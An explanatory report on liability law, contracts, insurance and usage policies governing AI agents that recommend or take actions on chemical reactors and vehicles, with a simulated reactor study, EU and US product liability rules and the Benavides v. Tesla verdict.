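# Liability and human final approval for AI agents that act on vehicles, plants and buildings

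## What an advisory agent does, and who decides

An AI agent is software built on a learned model, now usually a large language model, that plans steps, uses tools and can start actions by itself. Engineers have begun to connect such agents to physical systems such as chemical plants, power grids, buildings and vehicles. On most of these systems the agent is advisory, meaning it can recommend an action but not carry it out. An authorised person decides and must give final approval before the action happens. The rules that produce this arrangement include product liability law, contracts and insurance, the licensing of engineers and operators, and the certification of safety equipment. Most of these rules are older than the agents.

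### A reactor that loses its cooling

In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) simulated a stirred tank reactor in which a chemical reaction gives off heat. Raw material flows in through a feed valve, product leaves through a pump, and coolant in a jacket around the tank carries the heat away. The researchers gave a group of language-model agents the job of recovering the reactor from faults.

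One of the faults was fouling, the slow build-up of deposits on a surface that should conduct heat. As the deposits thicken, less heat reaches the coolant. The automatic temperature control opens the coolant valve wider, which works for a while. Then the valve nears its limit and the temperature keeps climbing. In the simulation, the temperature passes the normal safety threshold with the cooling at its maximum.

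More cooling is no longer available, so the reactor has to produce less heat. The agent therefore proposes reducing the flow of raw material by lowering the feed setpoint, the target value that a controller tries to hold. The controller would then work out how far to close the valve, and the plant would keep running but make less product. An experienced operator might well reach the same answer. The steps between the agent's proposal and the valve's movement depend on how the plant's control equipment fits together.

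### The layers of plant control

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. Descriptions of OT usually divide it into several layers, as does the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute.

The bottom layer consists of field devices. Sensors measure temperature, level and flow, and actuators, such as valves and pumps, change them. The next layer up consists of controllers, many of them programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which are small industrial computers. A controller works locally. It compares a measurement with its setpoint, adjusts an actuator, and repeats this for as long as the process runs, in cycles that last from milliseconds to minutes. NSPE's *The Engineer’s Duty in the Age of Industrial AI* (2026), an article for American professional engineers, emphasizes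 that a PLC on a chemical reactor closes a valve without input from any central system and keeps working if the network fails.

The supervisory system sits above the controllers. It collects their data, shows it on the operators' screens and sends setpoints to the controllers. Engineers usually call it a distributed control system when it runs a single site, and SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) when the equipment is spread over a region, as with a pipeline. The company's ordinary business network is above that. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber agencies, find most uses of language models on the business network and smaller predictive models closer to the equipment.

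A separate safety system has sensors, logic and valves whose only purpose is to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold. It is often independent of the ordinary controls, so that a failure in them cannot disable it. Older plants kept the two physically apart, while some newer designs let them exchange data.

Nobody approves each movement of the coolant valve. NIST calls human oversight essential in most safety-critical operations, but notes in the same guide that people may be unable to meet the timing a process demands, which is why automatic controllers are used. Final approval is needed only for changing the targets, switching the operating mode or overriding the controllers. The agent's new feed setpoint changes a target, so it needs approval.

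### From the proposal to the valve

The proposal is checked automatically before any person sees it. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of check. A symbolic check compares the proposal with a formal description of the plant to confirm, for example, that a valve exists and that the current operating mode permits the move. This takes almost no computation and catches proposals that refer to equipment the plant doesn't have, but it cannot predict how the process will respond. A simulation check predicts the response by copying the plant's state into a model, applying the proposal and running the model forward. It can catch a setpoint that looks reasonable but can't be reached, such as a lower temperature when the coolant valve is already fully open.

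According to the tutorial, the language model "never holds execution authority". When a check fails, the system sends the reason back to the model, which tries again. After a fixed number of failures, a pre-programmed safety routine takes over.

This worked fairly well in the simulated reactor. Vyas and colleagues tested two small OpenAI models, both far behind the leading models of late 2026, running each model ten times on each of three faults. GPT-4.1-mini found a setting that passed the checks in 28 of 30 runs, and GPT-4o-mini in 23. GPT-4o-mini did worst when the coolant valve jammed near its closed position. It succeeded in four of those ten runs, and none of its retries produced a setting that passed. Runs took about 52 seconds on average with GPT-4.1-mini and 43 with GPT-4o-mini. A better model would presumably succeed more often, but it would not remove a limit the researchers point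 out: the simulator can test a proposal only against faults that somebody has already modelled.

In that experiment, an accepted proposal went straight to the controllers. In an advisory arrangement, the proposed setpoint instead appears on the operator's screen with the agent's reasons, and the operator accepts, changes or rejects it.

An operator may have only minutes to decide whether to approve an agent's proposal. At T2 Laboratories in Jacksonville, Florida, operators reported a cooling problem in a 2,500-gallon reactor on 19 December 2007. About ten minutes later the vessel burst and its contents exploded, killing four employees. The federal board that investigates chemical accidents named a blocked water pipe or a failed valve as the likely origin of the problem (CSB, 2009). Ten minutes is ample for an agent that takes one minute to respond, and enough for an operator who is at the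 screen and trusts the proposal. It is rather tight for an operator who wants to check the heat balance or phone a supervisor first.

Safety engineers also do not rate the person very highly as a barrier. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives a typical figure of one in ten for the chance that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action when a safety function depends on it. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, one in a hundred may be achievable. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, a plant can count an alarm in the low-integrity class, together with the operator's response, as cutting a risk by a factor of up to ten. A plant that claims more has to treat the arrangement as a safety instrumented system, which requires stricter engineering. These figures are planning assumptions about how people respond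 to alarms and do not measure how well people judge an AI system's proposals, which could be easier or harder.

If the operator approves, the setpoint passes to the feed controller, which begins to close the valve. An interlock still blocks any command that might start a hazard, whether it came from an operator or the control system. If the agent had misread the fault and proposed more feed, and the operator had agreed, an interlock that forbids extra feed while the coolant valve is wide open would have stopped the command.

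A trip responds to the condition of the plant, regardless of who ordered what. If the temperature crosses the safe limit, for example, the safety system cuts the feed or shuts down the reactor. Under HSE's guidance, a trip should not reset itself without good justification, whereas an interlock releases as soon as the dangerous condition has passed.

The last barrier is a mechanical emergency relief system that lets pressure out before the vessel fails, but it can also be inadequate. CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Releases Final Report on Fatal 2024 Explosion* (2026) describes a runaway reaction at a caramel-colouring plant in Louisville, Kentucky, that overwhelmed the relief system of another 2,500-gallon reactor. The system needed to be about four times larger to handle the reaction. The blast killed two workers in a control room 40 feet away.

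In both accidents the company had not understood the reaction that destroyed its plant. The automatic stops along the route, including interlocks, trips, relief valves and simulators, are all designed around hazards that somebody foresaw. A simulator built at T2 by people unaware of the second, hotter reaction could therefore have passed a fatal setting as safe. An operator might notice something that nobody had foreseen, which is a reason to keep a person on the route. It is a limited reason, though, because the people at these two plants knew no more about the chemistry than had been built into their equipment.

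### Three levels of authority

The plant decides beforehand how much the agent may do on its own. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) labels the three common settings advisory, supervised and constrained autonomous.

An agent with authority only to advise reports that heat transfer in the reactor is failing, recommends less feed and perhaps suggests calling the shift supervisor. The operator decides how much to cut the feed and enters the number. An agent with authority to propose for approval prepares the exact command, say a cut of 15 per cent, and the operator confirms it. The agent is advisory in both cases, because the feed doesn't change until a person acts. But an operator who has to choose the number must think about the reactor, at least briefly. Confirming a prepared command can be faster, but it also lets the operator agree without having worked through the problem.

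The remaining setting allows the agent to act alone within an operating envelope, a set of limits fixed in advance. The plant's engineers might let it move the feed setpoint between 80 and 100 per cent of normal, no faster than a stated rate, and only while the temperature sensors agree. Within these limits, the agent can cut the feed by 15 per cent without anyone's confirmation. If heavier fouling calls for a cut of 40 per cent, that is outside the envelope and counts as an exception, a situation that the agent must refer to a person.

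Under this setting, a person approves the agent's limits once, when nothing is going wrong. This has clear advantages over asking for a decision nine minutes into a cooling failure, but it means that much depends on the limits being right. NSPE's article accepts AI that optimises within the bounds of a PLC's interlocks, and objects only to decisions that go beyond what those interlocks were meant to handle. For the same reason, an agent must have no way to widen its own limits. It may lose authority during an incident if a sensor is suspect, but it must never be given more because it claims that the situation demands bolder action.

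The rules about who answers for the result must be a good part of why so many agents stay at the two lower settings, because lack of ability does not fully explain it. The research organisation METR rates software tasks by how long they take a skilled person. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours at a 50 per cent success rate, with a wide margin of error. By November, newer models had reached about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Software is a different trade, and success half the time would be a poor standard for a reactor, but two small and dated models handled most of the simulated cooling faults.

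### Four kinds of rule

A plant manager who asks whether the agent may close the feed valve by itself can get several answers, because the relevant rules work in different ways.

Some rules determine who pays after harm. If the reactor bursts and debris injures a neighbour, a court may have to decide whether the plant's owner, the agent's supplier, or both must compensate the neighbour. Some claims require proof that somebody was careless, but under strict liability the maker of a defective product pays without such proof. These rules attach a possible cost to letting the agent operate the valve but do not forbid it, so each company judges beforehand whether the benefit is worth that cost. The operator's click also matters under these rules, because a supplier can argue that its software only gave advice and that a trained person chose to follow it.

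Other limits are private terms between companies. The supplier may state in its contract that the agent's output is advice and that the customer makes every operating decision. An insurer may cover the plant on condition that a qualified person approves each change of setpoint. These terms can be stricter than any statute, and the companies can rewrite them at the next renewal if both sides agree. They generally bind only the parties that agreed to them, which would not include a neighbour of the plant.

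A public authority licenses individuals to do certain work, such as sealing the design of a control system or, in some industries, running the plant, and it can withdraw the licence from someone who does the work badly. Where the law reserves a decision for a licence holder, a person who holds the licence and may lose it must approve the agent's proposal, even if the agent is competent and has a spotless record in simulation. The supplier and the owner cannot waive this requirement by contract.

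For approval before use, a certifier examines an item such as the reactor's trip system, or a government department examines a type of vehicle, and the approved item may then operate within the stated conditions. Nobody has to confirm each step the machine takes, because the scrutiny has already taken place. This is difficult to apply to a learned model because the scrutiny covers a particular version, and Vyas and colleagues warn in their tutorial that a model hosted in the cloud may change without notice. They recommend fixing the version, recording it with every decision, and replaying a library of past faults whenever it changes. That is sound engineering practice, but a certifier would still have to decide whether the updated model is the same thing that it approved.

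## Product liability when software recommends or acts

A neighbour hurt by debris from a burst reactor can sue the plant for carelessness, but must show what somebody there did wrong. In a strict liability claim against the maker of the plant's AI agent, the neighbour does not have to show that anyone did something wrong, but must still prove that the agent is a product, that it was defective, that the defect caused the harm, and that the law covers that kind of harm.

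When a pressure vessel cracks along a bad weld, proving that a defect caused the harm is mostly a job for metallurgists. Proof is harder with software because it can change after the sale and its maker may be unable to explain a particular output. If an agent only advises, a person also decides whether to act on its output before any harm occurs. The European Union has just rewritten its product liability law with software in mind, while American courts are fitting software into doctrines they developed for physical goods.

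### What the European claim covers

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), number 2024/2853, replaces rules from 1985. Each member state must write it into national law, and claimants will sue under those national laws, which will cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The directive originally gave the date as 9 December, but the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that this was corrected. An agent sold before the new laws apply stays under the old rules, which left unclear whether software was a product.

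The new text makes clear that software, including an AI system, is a product whether it runs on the plant's own computer or in the supplier's cloud, and that whoever develops it is its manufacturer. This includes a company that develops software for its own use, so a chemical firm that writes its own agent could face a product liability claim. Free open-source software falls outside the rules if nobody supplies it commercially, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

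Advisory agents raise a further difficulty because information, which the Directive's preamble says includes e-books, media files and mere source code, does not count as a product. A supplier might argue that an on-screen recommendation to increase feed is also information, like a sentence in an engineering handbook. The argument looks weak because the neighbour's complaint would be about the program that produced the recommendation, and the preamble lists AI systems among the software the Directive covers. No court has yet decided the point under the new rules.

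Only natural persons, not companies, can claim for their losses. The law covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It excludes damage to the defective product itself, purely financial loss, and property used only for professional purposes. The neighbour can therefore claim for a broken leg and a flattened greenhouse, and an operator can claim for injuries suffered in the control room. An insurer that has paid the neighbour may take over the neighbour's claim. The plant's owner cannot use these rules to recover the price of the reactor or the lost production, and must rely on contracts and insurance instead.

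### Defects in software that keeps changing

Under Article 7 of the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The expectations are those of the public at large, so the plant manager's opinion of the agent is not decisive. A court must consider all the circumstances, including the instructions, the uses the maker could reasonably foresee, the other equipment that customers will connect, and any ability of the product to keep learning after the sale.

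According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. Showing that nobody programmed the agent to propose more feed would therefore do little for a supplier's defence. The court must also take into account whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so, as when a smoke alarm fails to sound. An agent sold to help reactors recover from faults has much the same purpose, so it might be defective simply because it missed the fouling.

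A better version on the market does not by itself make the older one defective, so suppliers whose models improve every few months can release an improvement without conceding that the earlier model was unsafe. They still have to check what each release does. A maker can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market, but Article 11 removes that defence when the defect comes from software, an update, a missing safety update or a connected digital service within the maker's control.

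The maker keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, itself or through another company. A supplier that hosts its agent in the cloud can almost always do this. Vyas and colleagues warned plant operators that a cloud-hosted model may change without notice, and under these rules the supplier remains liable for the result because it can make those changes. The position is different if the operator never installs a safety update that the supplier sent, because that omission is beyond the maker's control.

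The Directive also keeps a defence for makers who can prove that the most advanced knowledge available while they controlled the product was not enough to reveal the defect. Suppliers of language models may find this defence hard to use because the industry already knows that the models sometimes produce wrong answers that sound confident. That general weakness is known even if nobody had met the particular error before.

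### Evidence and presumptions

A neighbour cannot inspect the agent or the plant, but under Article 9 of the Directive, a claimant who has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose more evidence. The order may cover only what is necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for instance by restricting attendance at a hearing. The defendant may also have to compile new documents. In the reactor case, useful evidence would include the sensor readings, the agent's proposals, the results of the automatic checks and the version of the model running at the time.

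The court presumes that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Such rules could include those under the EU AI Act, and a product without legally required logging counts as breaking one. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect.

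A wrong setpoint can be a much less obvious malfunction than the preamble's example of an exploding bottle. Article 10 therefore contains a further presumption for complex cases. It applies where the claimant has shown that the defect or causal link is likely but, despite disclosure, faces excessive difficulty in proving it. The preamble mentions machine learning as a source of such difficulty, and a claimant can show the difficulty without explaining how the AI system works. The maker can rebut all these presumptions.

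Lawyers disagree about how much this changes. According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, Sweden thinks the presumptions effectively reverse the burden of proof, whereas the directive's preamble states that they should avoid a reversal. The difference would matter little if an agent had doubled the feed during a cooling failure, but a good deal if it had made a small change and the reactor might have burst anyway.

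### When the plant becomes the maker

A plant operator that modifies an agent it bought can become liable as its manufacturer. Under Article 8 of the Directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it into service, takes on a manufacturer's liability. Product safety rules may define what is substantial. Where they set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and also changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new hazard or raises the risk.

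Suppose a plant buys an advisory agent and connects its output directly to the controllers. If the supplier's risk assessment assumed that an operator would approve each proposal, the change probably meets both conditions. The neighbour could then sue the plant as the maker of an autonomous agent, even though the plant bought an advisory one. To avoid liability, the plant would have to prove that the defect lay in a part of the product that its change did not affect, which would be difficult if the complaint is that nobody checked the proposal. If the supplier had consented to the new connection, the modification would count as within the supplier's control and the supplier would stay liable. Both companies therefore have a reason not to connect an advisory agent to the controllers until somebody has assessed that use.

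Under the preamble, continuous learning can also count as a substantial modification, even if nobody physically alters the product. A substantial modification restarts the ten-year period within which victims can claim.

Under Article 13, a third party's act or omission does not reduce what the maker owes the victim if a defect also caused the damage. In the neighbour's claim, the operator who approved the proposal is a third party. A court may reduce the payment only for the fault of the injured person, or of someone for whom that person is responsible. If the agent's supplier and the developer of the model inside it are both liable, the neighbour can claim the whole sum from either and leave them to divide it. No contract between the companies can limit the neighbour's claim.

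### Which states have passed the law

At least four of the 27 member states had transposed the Product Liability Directive into national law by late November 2026, ahead of the 9 December deadline. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026*, which covers central and south-eastern Europe, lists Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia as finished, and Reed Smith had listed Lithuania that summer. Austria, Bulgaria, Czechia, Poland, Romania and Slovenia had drafts or bills but no law.

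Germany's parliament held the first reading of its bill on 4 March, and the law is planned to take effect on 9 December, according to A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026). Reed Smith's summer survey placed Germany and the Netherlands among the most advanced of the countries that had not finished their bills. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain, and only a working group in France.

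In a country that is late in passing its new law, a victim has to rely on the older one until then. In Romania, for example, a 2004 statute stays in force until the government's draft passes. Bulgaria's draft would apply retroactively to products sold from 9 December, so a supplier there cannot safely assume that the old law will govern products sold during the delay.

The national versions also differ, although the Directive leaves little room for it. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that the Swedish and Finnish drafts drop the word "excessive" from the presumption for complex cases, which may let more claimants use the presumption. Finland also does not let makers argue in their defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. On disclosure, Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, reports that Denmark's draft lets courts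 order defendants to compile new documents, while Finland's limits orders to existing evidence.

### American product law

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and a claimant may first have to argue that stand-alone software is a product. A Florida jury has already divided the blame between a driver and the maker of his car's driver-assistance software. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports the maker in that case, describes Florida's two tests for a defective design.

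The consumer-expectations test resembles the European one. A product fails if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. For the reactor agent, an expert might propose a version that cannot recommend more feed while the coolant valve is fully open.

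Florida's courts judge a product's design by the knowledge available when the maker produced it. This rule suits a car better than a cloud service, because if a supplier changes its agent every month, the parties could dispute which month's knowledge applies.

A claimant can also argue that the maker failed to warn of a danger. The Chamber maintains that Florida law requires no warning of obvious risks. Under the European rules, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A label with instructions for operators to verify every recommendation would therefore help an American supplier more than a European one, though it might not protect either from liability.

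American claimants also sometimes benefit from presumptions. *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (Rabb, August 2026) reports that a Florida appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford over a modified Mustang that exploded in 2017.

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, deals with AI more directly. It applies to defendants who developed, modified or used AI, so it covers the company running the plant as well as the supplier. Under Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, they may not argue in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The definition of AI includes systems whose outputs can influence physical environments, which fits a reactor agent.

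The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow. The neighbour must still establish a defect or carelessness under the ordinary rules. Defendants also keep their other arguments, and can present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the comparative fault of any other person (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The California Legislature (2025) clarified these points in amendments in September 2025, shortly before the bill became law.

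The statute removes an excuse that is useful mainly when an agent has acted alone. It does not stop a supplier from blaming an operator who approved the action, so a cautious supplier in California could reasonably conclude that it is better to have an operator approve what the agent does.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot assists with driving, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to intervene. McGee dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. She was killed and he was seriously injured.

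The plaintiffs argued that the design lacked three features, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's brief: geofencing to stop Autopilot from working on that kind of road, a camera to check whether the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. Their lawyer also told the jury that the name Autopilot misled people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. Tesla argued that the distracted driver was entirely at fault.

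On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent to blame and the driver 67 per cent, as Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025) reported. The jury valued the victims' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim, against Tesla alone. Tesla's total was about $242.6 million, which most reports round to $243 million.

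McGee's share of the blame therefore reduced the compensation Tesla owed by about $86 million. Article 13 of the European Directive would not have allowed that reduction, because McGee counts as a third party in the victims' claim. If a European court had valued the losses in the same way, the victims could have claimed all $129 million from Tesla, which could then have sought McGee's share from him. Many European victims would claim first from the vehicle's keeper or the keeper's insurer. The Directive provides only for compensation, so it has no equivalent of the $200 million in punitive damages.

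Tesla asked the trial court to throw out the verdict or order a new trial, then appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. In a brief supporting Tesla, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that McGee had overridden the car's safety features by steering and accelerating. It adds that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that braking for hazards outside the lane can make a car stop for things that aren't there when another car is close behind.

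The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the judgment reversed or, failing that, the punitive award cut to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the limit is based on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, punitive damages would fall to roughly $128 million and the total to about $170 million. If it is based on the victims' full losses, the limit would be $387 million, so the punitive award would not need to be cut.

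The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending in August 2026. The jury's verdict does not bind other courts and may be overturned. But it showed suppliers that a jury can blame the person who was supposed to be watching a system and still find the system defective.

### The reactor accident with and without approval

Suppose that, in the earlier example of the reactor with the fouled cooling jacket, the agent misreads the fault and calls for more feed. The plant never fitted the interlock that should have blocked the command, and the relief system is too small. The vessel bursts, injuring the operator and a neighbour, whose losses come to €1 million.

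In one version of the accident, the agent displays a proposal to increase the feed, and the operator confirms it four minutes after the first alarm. In the other, the increase is within operating limits that the plant's engineers set a year earlier, and the agent raises the feed without anyone confirming it.

If no human approved the action, the neighbour's case is fairly simple to make. The agent raised the feed to a reactor that was losing its cooling, and the reactor burst. The command will be in the log, and a court might well call it an obvious malfunction. The supplier can point to the missing interlock and the engineers who allowed extra feed while the coolant valve was wide open. Under the European rules, those mistakes would not reduce the neighbour's claim against the supplier, as long as the agent was defective and the defect contributed to the damage. They would matter later if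 the supplier tried to recover part of the €1 million from the plant under national law.

If an operator approved the action, the supplier has more arguments available. It can dispute the defect by arguing that it sold advice to trained people, who know that advice is sometimes wrong, so the public cannot expect every proposal to be safe. It can dispute causation by arguing that the operator had the readings on the screen and made the decision. The causation argument would succeed completely only if the court treated the operator's decision, rather than the defect, as the cause. In Europe, the supplier would still owe the neighbour €1 million if the court found that both had contributed.

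In an American state that divides damages by fault, as Florida did in Tesla's case, the same approval could greatly reduce what the supplier pays. If a jury copied the split in *Benavides*, the supplier would pay 33% of the compensation. The operator's side would bear the rest, and in practice the plant would usually pay it, because employers are generally liable for their staff's carelessness at work. If there were no operator's decision to blame, the supplier could still try to put some of the fault on the engineers who set the envelope, but they would be a less obvious choice than the operator.

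Approval changes which of the plant's decisions a court examines. Without an approval, the neighbour's lawyers would look at how the engineers chose the limits, what tests they ran and why they left out the interlock. If the operator did approve, they would look at those four minutes, and at whether the plant had trained the operator, had enough people on shift and left time to check. An approval does not excuse the plant from any of this. A company that gives one tired operator a hundred proposals a night may be careless even if the operator is not.

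An injured operator probably loses the most from having approved the agent's action. If a neighbour is injured, the operator is a third party whose mistake does not reduce the neighbour's claim under European law. But if the operator is injured, the same mistake is the injured person's own fault, so the court may reduce or refuse compensation. If the agent had acted alone, there would be no approval decision to count against the operator.

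### Whether approval is there to take the blame

Makers have an incentive to keep a person in the loop to take the blame, though that may not be their main reason. Tesla argued that its driver was wholly responsible. The jury accepted this only in part, but that still cut the compensation Tesla owed by two-thirds. A plant operator is in a similar position to that driver, with the added disadvantage that the agent's exact command and the operator's click are both on record.

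Suppliers have an incentive to require human approval because it can shift blame, but this does not prove that they require it for that reason. A supplier would also insist on approval if it distrusted its own model or thought an operator might notice a leak that no sensor covers. The suspicion that suppliers want to shift blame is also stronger in some places than others. Approval does little to protect a European supplier against an injured neighbour's claim, so if shifting blame were the whole purpose, we would expect suppliers to care about approval much less in Europe than in Florida. Approval still helps suppliers everywhere against the operator's own claim and in disputes between the companies.

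If a supplier blames the operator, the better reply is that the supplier should have expected the operator to rely on the agent. Under the preamble to the Directive, foreseeable use includes "misuse that is not unreasonable under the circumstances", for example by a machine user who loses concentration. An operator who has seen two hundred correct proposals and confirms the next without much thought is much like that user. HSE's guidance shows that plants already allow for missed alarms in their safety planning, so a supplier that sells to them could hardly claim it did not foresee that operators miss things.

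On this view, over-reliance is partly a design defect, and the maker has to reduce it like any other foreseeable hazard. The plaintiffs' case against Tesla followed this reasoning, since geofencing and the camera would both have limited how far a driver could rely on Autopilot. A reactor agent could have equivalent limits, such as giving advice only on faults its maker has tested, or requiring the operator to enter the new feed setpoint instead of confirming the agent's. Under the risk-utility test, an injured person could present either as a reasonable alternative design.

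The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects that makers do not have to produce foolproof products, and that punishing them for offering one safety feature without others will discourage companies from offering any. The objection has some force, particularly where the extra feature introduces a risk of its own. In an emergency as short as the one at T2, a screen that delayed a correct proposal until the operator completed a set of checks could leave the plant too little time to recover, and a lawyer could then call that screen the defect.

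## Contracts and insurance

The owner of a burst reactor may lose far more money than the injured neighbour, because production stops until a replacement vessel is running. Smaller errors, such as an agent cutting the feed because of a faulty sensor, can ruin a batch without hurting anyone. The European Directive gives companies no claim for such losses, and American courts generally leave purely financial losses between businesses to their contracts. The usual reasoning is that two companies can agree in advance who bears a risk, adjust the price and insure the rest, whereas the neighbour could not negotiate.

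### From the model developer to the plant

Several companies may have helped build or run the agent that made the mistake. A developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI runs the language model. A software vendor pays for access to it and builds the reactor agent. A system integrator, an engineering firm that makes equipment from different suppliers work together, installs the agent and links it to the plant's controls. Each company typically has a contract only with the next one in the chain, so a plant that loses a batch has to seek compensation first from the integrator or the vendor.

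The developer will probably bear little of the loss. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer, here the vendor, receives the model "as is", with no promise that its output is accurate. Neither side owes the other for lost profits or lost production. Other damages cannot exceed the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. These limits also cover claims of negligence and strict product liability, as far as the law permits.

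The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement has a similar cap and also excludes lost profits. It is slightly more generous to customers because OpenAI promises that the service will match its documentation and lifts the cap for gross negligence. OpenAI's Business Terms also exclude indirect losses, according to *Exclusion of indirect and consequential damages*, an entry on ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms.

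Suppose a chemical company builds its own agent, buys access to the model directly from Anthropic and pays €40,000 in a year. The agent's mistake ruins a batch worth €200,000 and stops a reactor for ten days, losing €300,000 of production a day. The contract excludes claims for the €3 million of lost production. The company might recover up to €40,000 for the batch if it could show that Anthropic was liable, which is hard when the model comes without a warranty. It would bear at least €3.16 million of the loss itself.

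A vendor that promised its customers full compensation would take on a risk it could not pass back to the developer. It therefore has a strong reason to put similar limits in its own contract, and so does the integrator. A large chemical company may have the bargaining power to refuse those limits, but otherwise most of the loss stays with the plant.

### What the developers require

The developers also restrict how customers use their models. The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas. It has rules for hardware that acts on a model's output without human approval and could injure someone, including vehicles, heavy machinery, pressure systems, emergency shutoffs and industrial processes.

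Anthropic requires that a qualified person be able to watch such hardware and stop it at any time, but does not require a person to approve each action. The hardware must stop or hold a safe state when that person intervenes or when it loses its connection to the model. The hardware or a separate controller must also enforce any physical limits, such as those on temperature and pressure, independently of the model's output. An agent controlling a reactor could therefore cut the feed by itself within an operating envelope, provided that an operator was watching and the interlocks did not depend on the agent.

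These requirements do not apply if a qualified person reviews the agent's commands before the equipment carries them out. A vendor can therefore comply either by adding a confirmation button or by making sure that every customer has independent limits and a qualified person ready to stop the equipment. A chemical plant probably has most of these safeguards already, but the button is much cheaper for a vendor that sells to many sites and cannot inspect them all.

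The policy is less clear about critical infrastructure. The main rule forbids customers to destroy, disrupt or break into power grids, water treatment and similar systems, and an authorised agent that keeps a waterworks running does none of those things. But a later reminder describes the policy as prohibiting "actions related to" critical infrastructure, which, taken literally, would cover running the waterworks too. The narrower reading fits better with Anthropic's statement that it does not categorically exclude any industry, but a water company's lawyers would probably still want Anthropic to confirm it in writing.

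OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, are stricter about review. They prohibit automating high-stakes actions without human review if the actions materially affect a person's safety or other important interests. The listed areas include critical infrastructure and product safety components, but they are only examples, so the rule could cover a chemical reactor even if the plant isn't considered critical infrastructure.

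The policy does not define human review, however. The engineers who set an operating envelope have arguably reviewed every move the agent can make inside it. OpenAI might disagree, so a vendor that would lose access to the model by guessing wrong will probably have an operator confirm each action. OpenAI can also grant partners case-by-case exceptions, which cover only the approved use.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both tightened their rules. In 2025 Anthropic clarified that its human oversight requirement applied to output for consumers and not to dealings between businesses, so it did not cover most industrial agents. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) already required human review of high-stakes "decisions" in the same areas, but a vendor could have argued that moving a feed setpoint was not such a decision. The new version covers "actions", which makes that argument much harder to make.

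OpenAI gave 30 days' notice of its change, and Anthropic can normally change its commercial terms with the same notice. That is very short for a plant, where a change to the control system may have to wait for the next planned shutdown. Human approval of every action satisfies both companies' current rules, so a vendor has a further reason to keep the agent advisory if it wants to avoid rebuilding its product whenever a policy changes.

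### If the plant skips the review

A clause that requires review does not change the model's ability to work out the right feed setpoint. The vendor makes the agent advisory by sending its proposals to a screen and giving it no write access to the controllers. The vendor can then require the plant, by contract, to keep that arrangement. The model developer can enforce the review requirement by suspending access, and Anthropic accepts no liability for a customer's losses during such a suspension.

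Suppose the plant's staff get tired of confirming proposals and connect the agent directly to the controllers, with no independent limit on the feed. The reactor bursts and a neighbour suffers €1 million in losses. If the model was also defective, the neighbour can claim the whole sum from the model's developer under the European rules.

The developer can then turn to the vendor. Anthropic's terms require the vendor to indemnify Anthropic, meaning to cover its legal costs and damages, against outsiders' claims related to any use that breaks the Usage Policy, including use by the vendor's own customers. The liability cap of 12 months' fees does not apply to this indemnity, so a vendor that paid €40,000 for the model could owe €1 million because of something the plant's staff did. The vendor can recover the money from the plant only if its own contract has a matching clause and the plant can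 pay.

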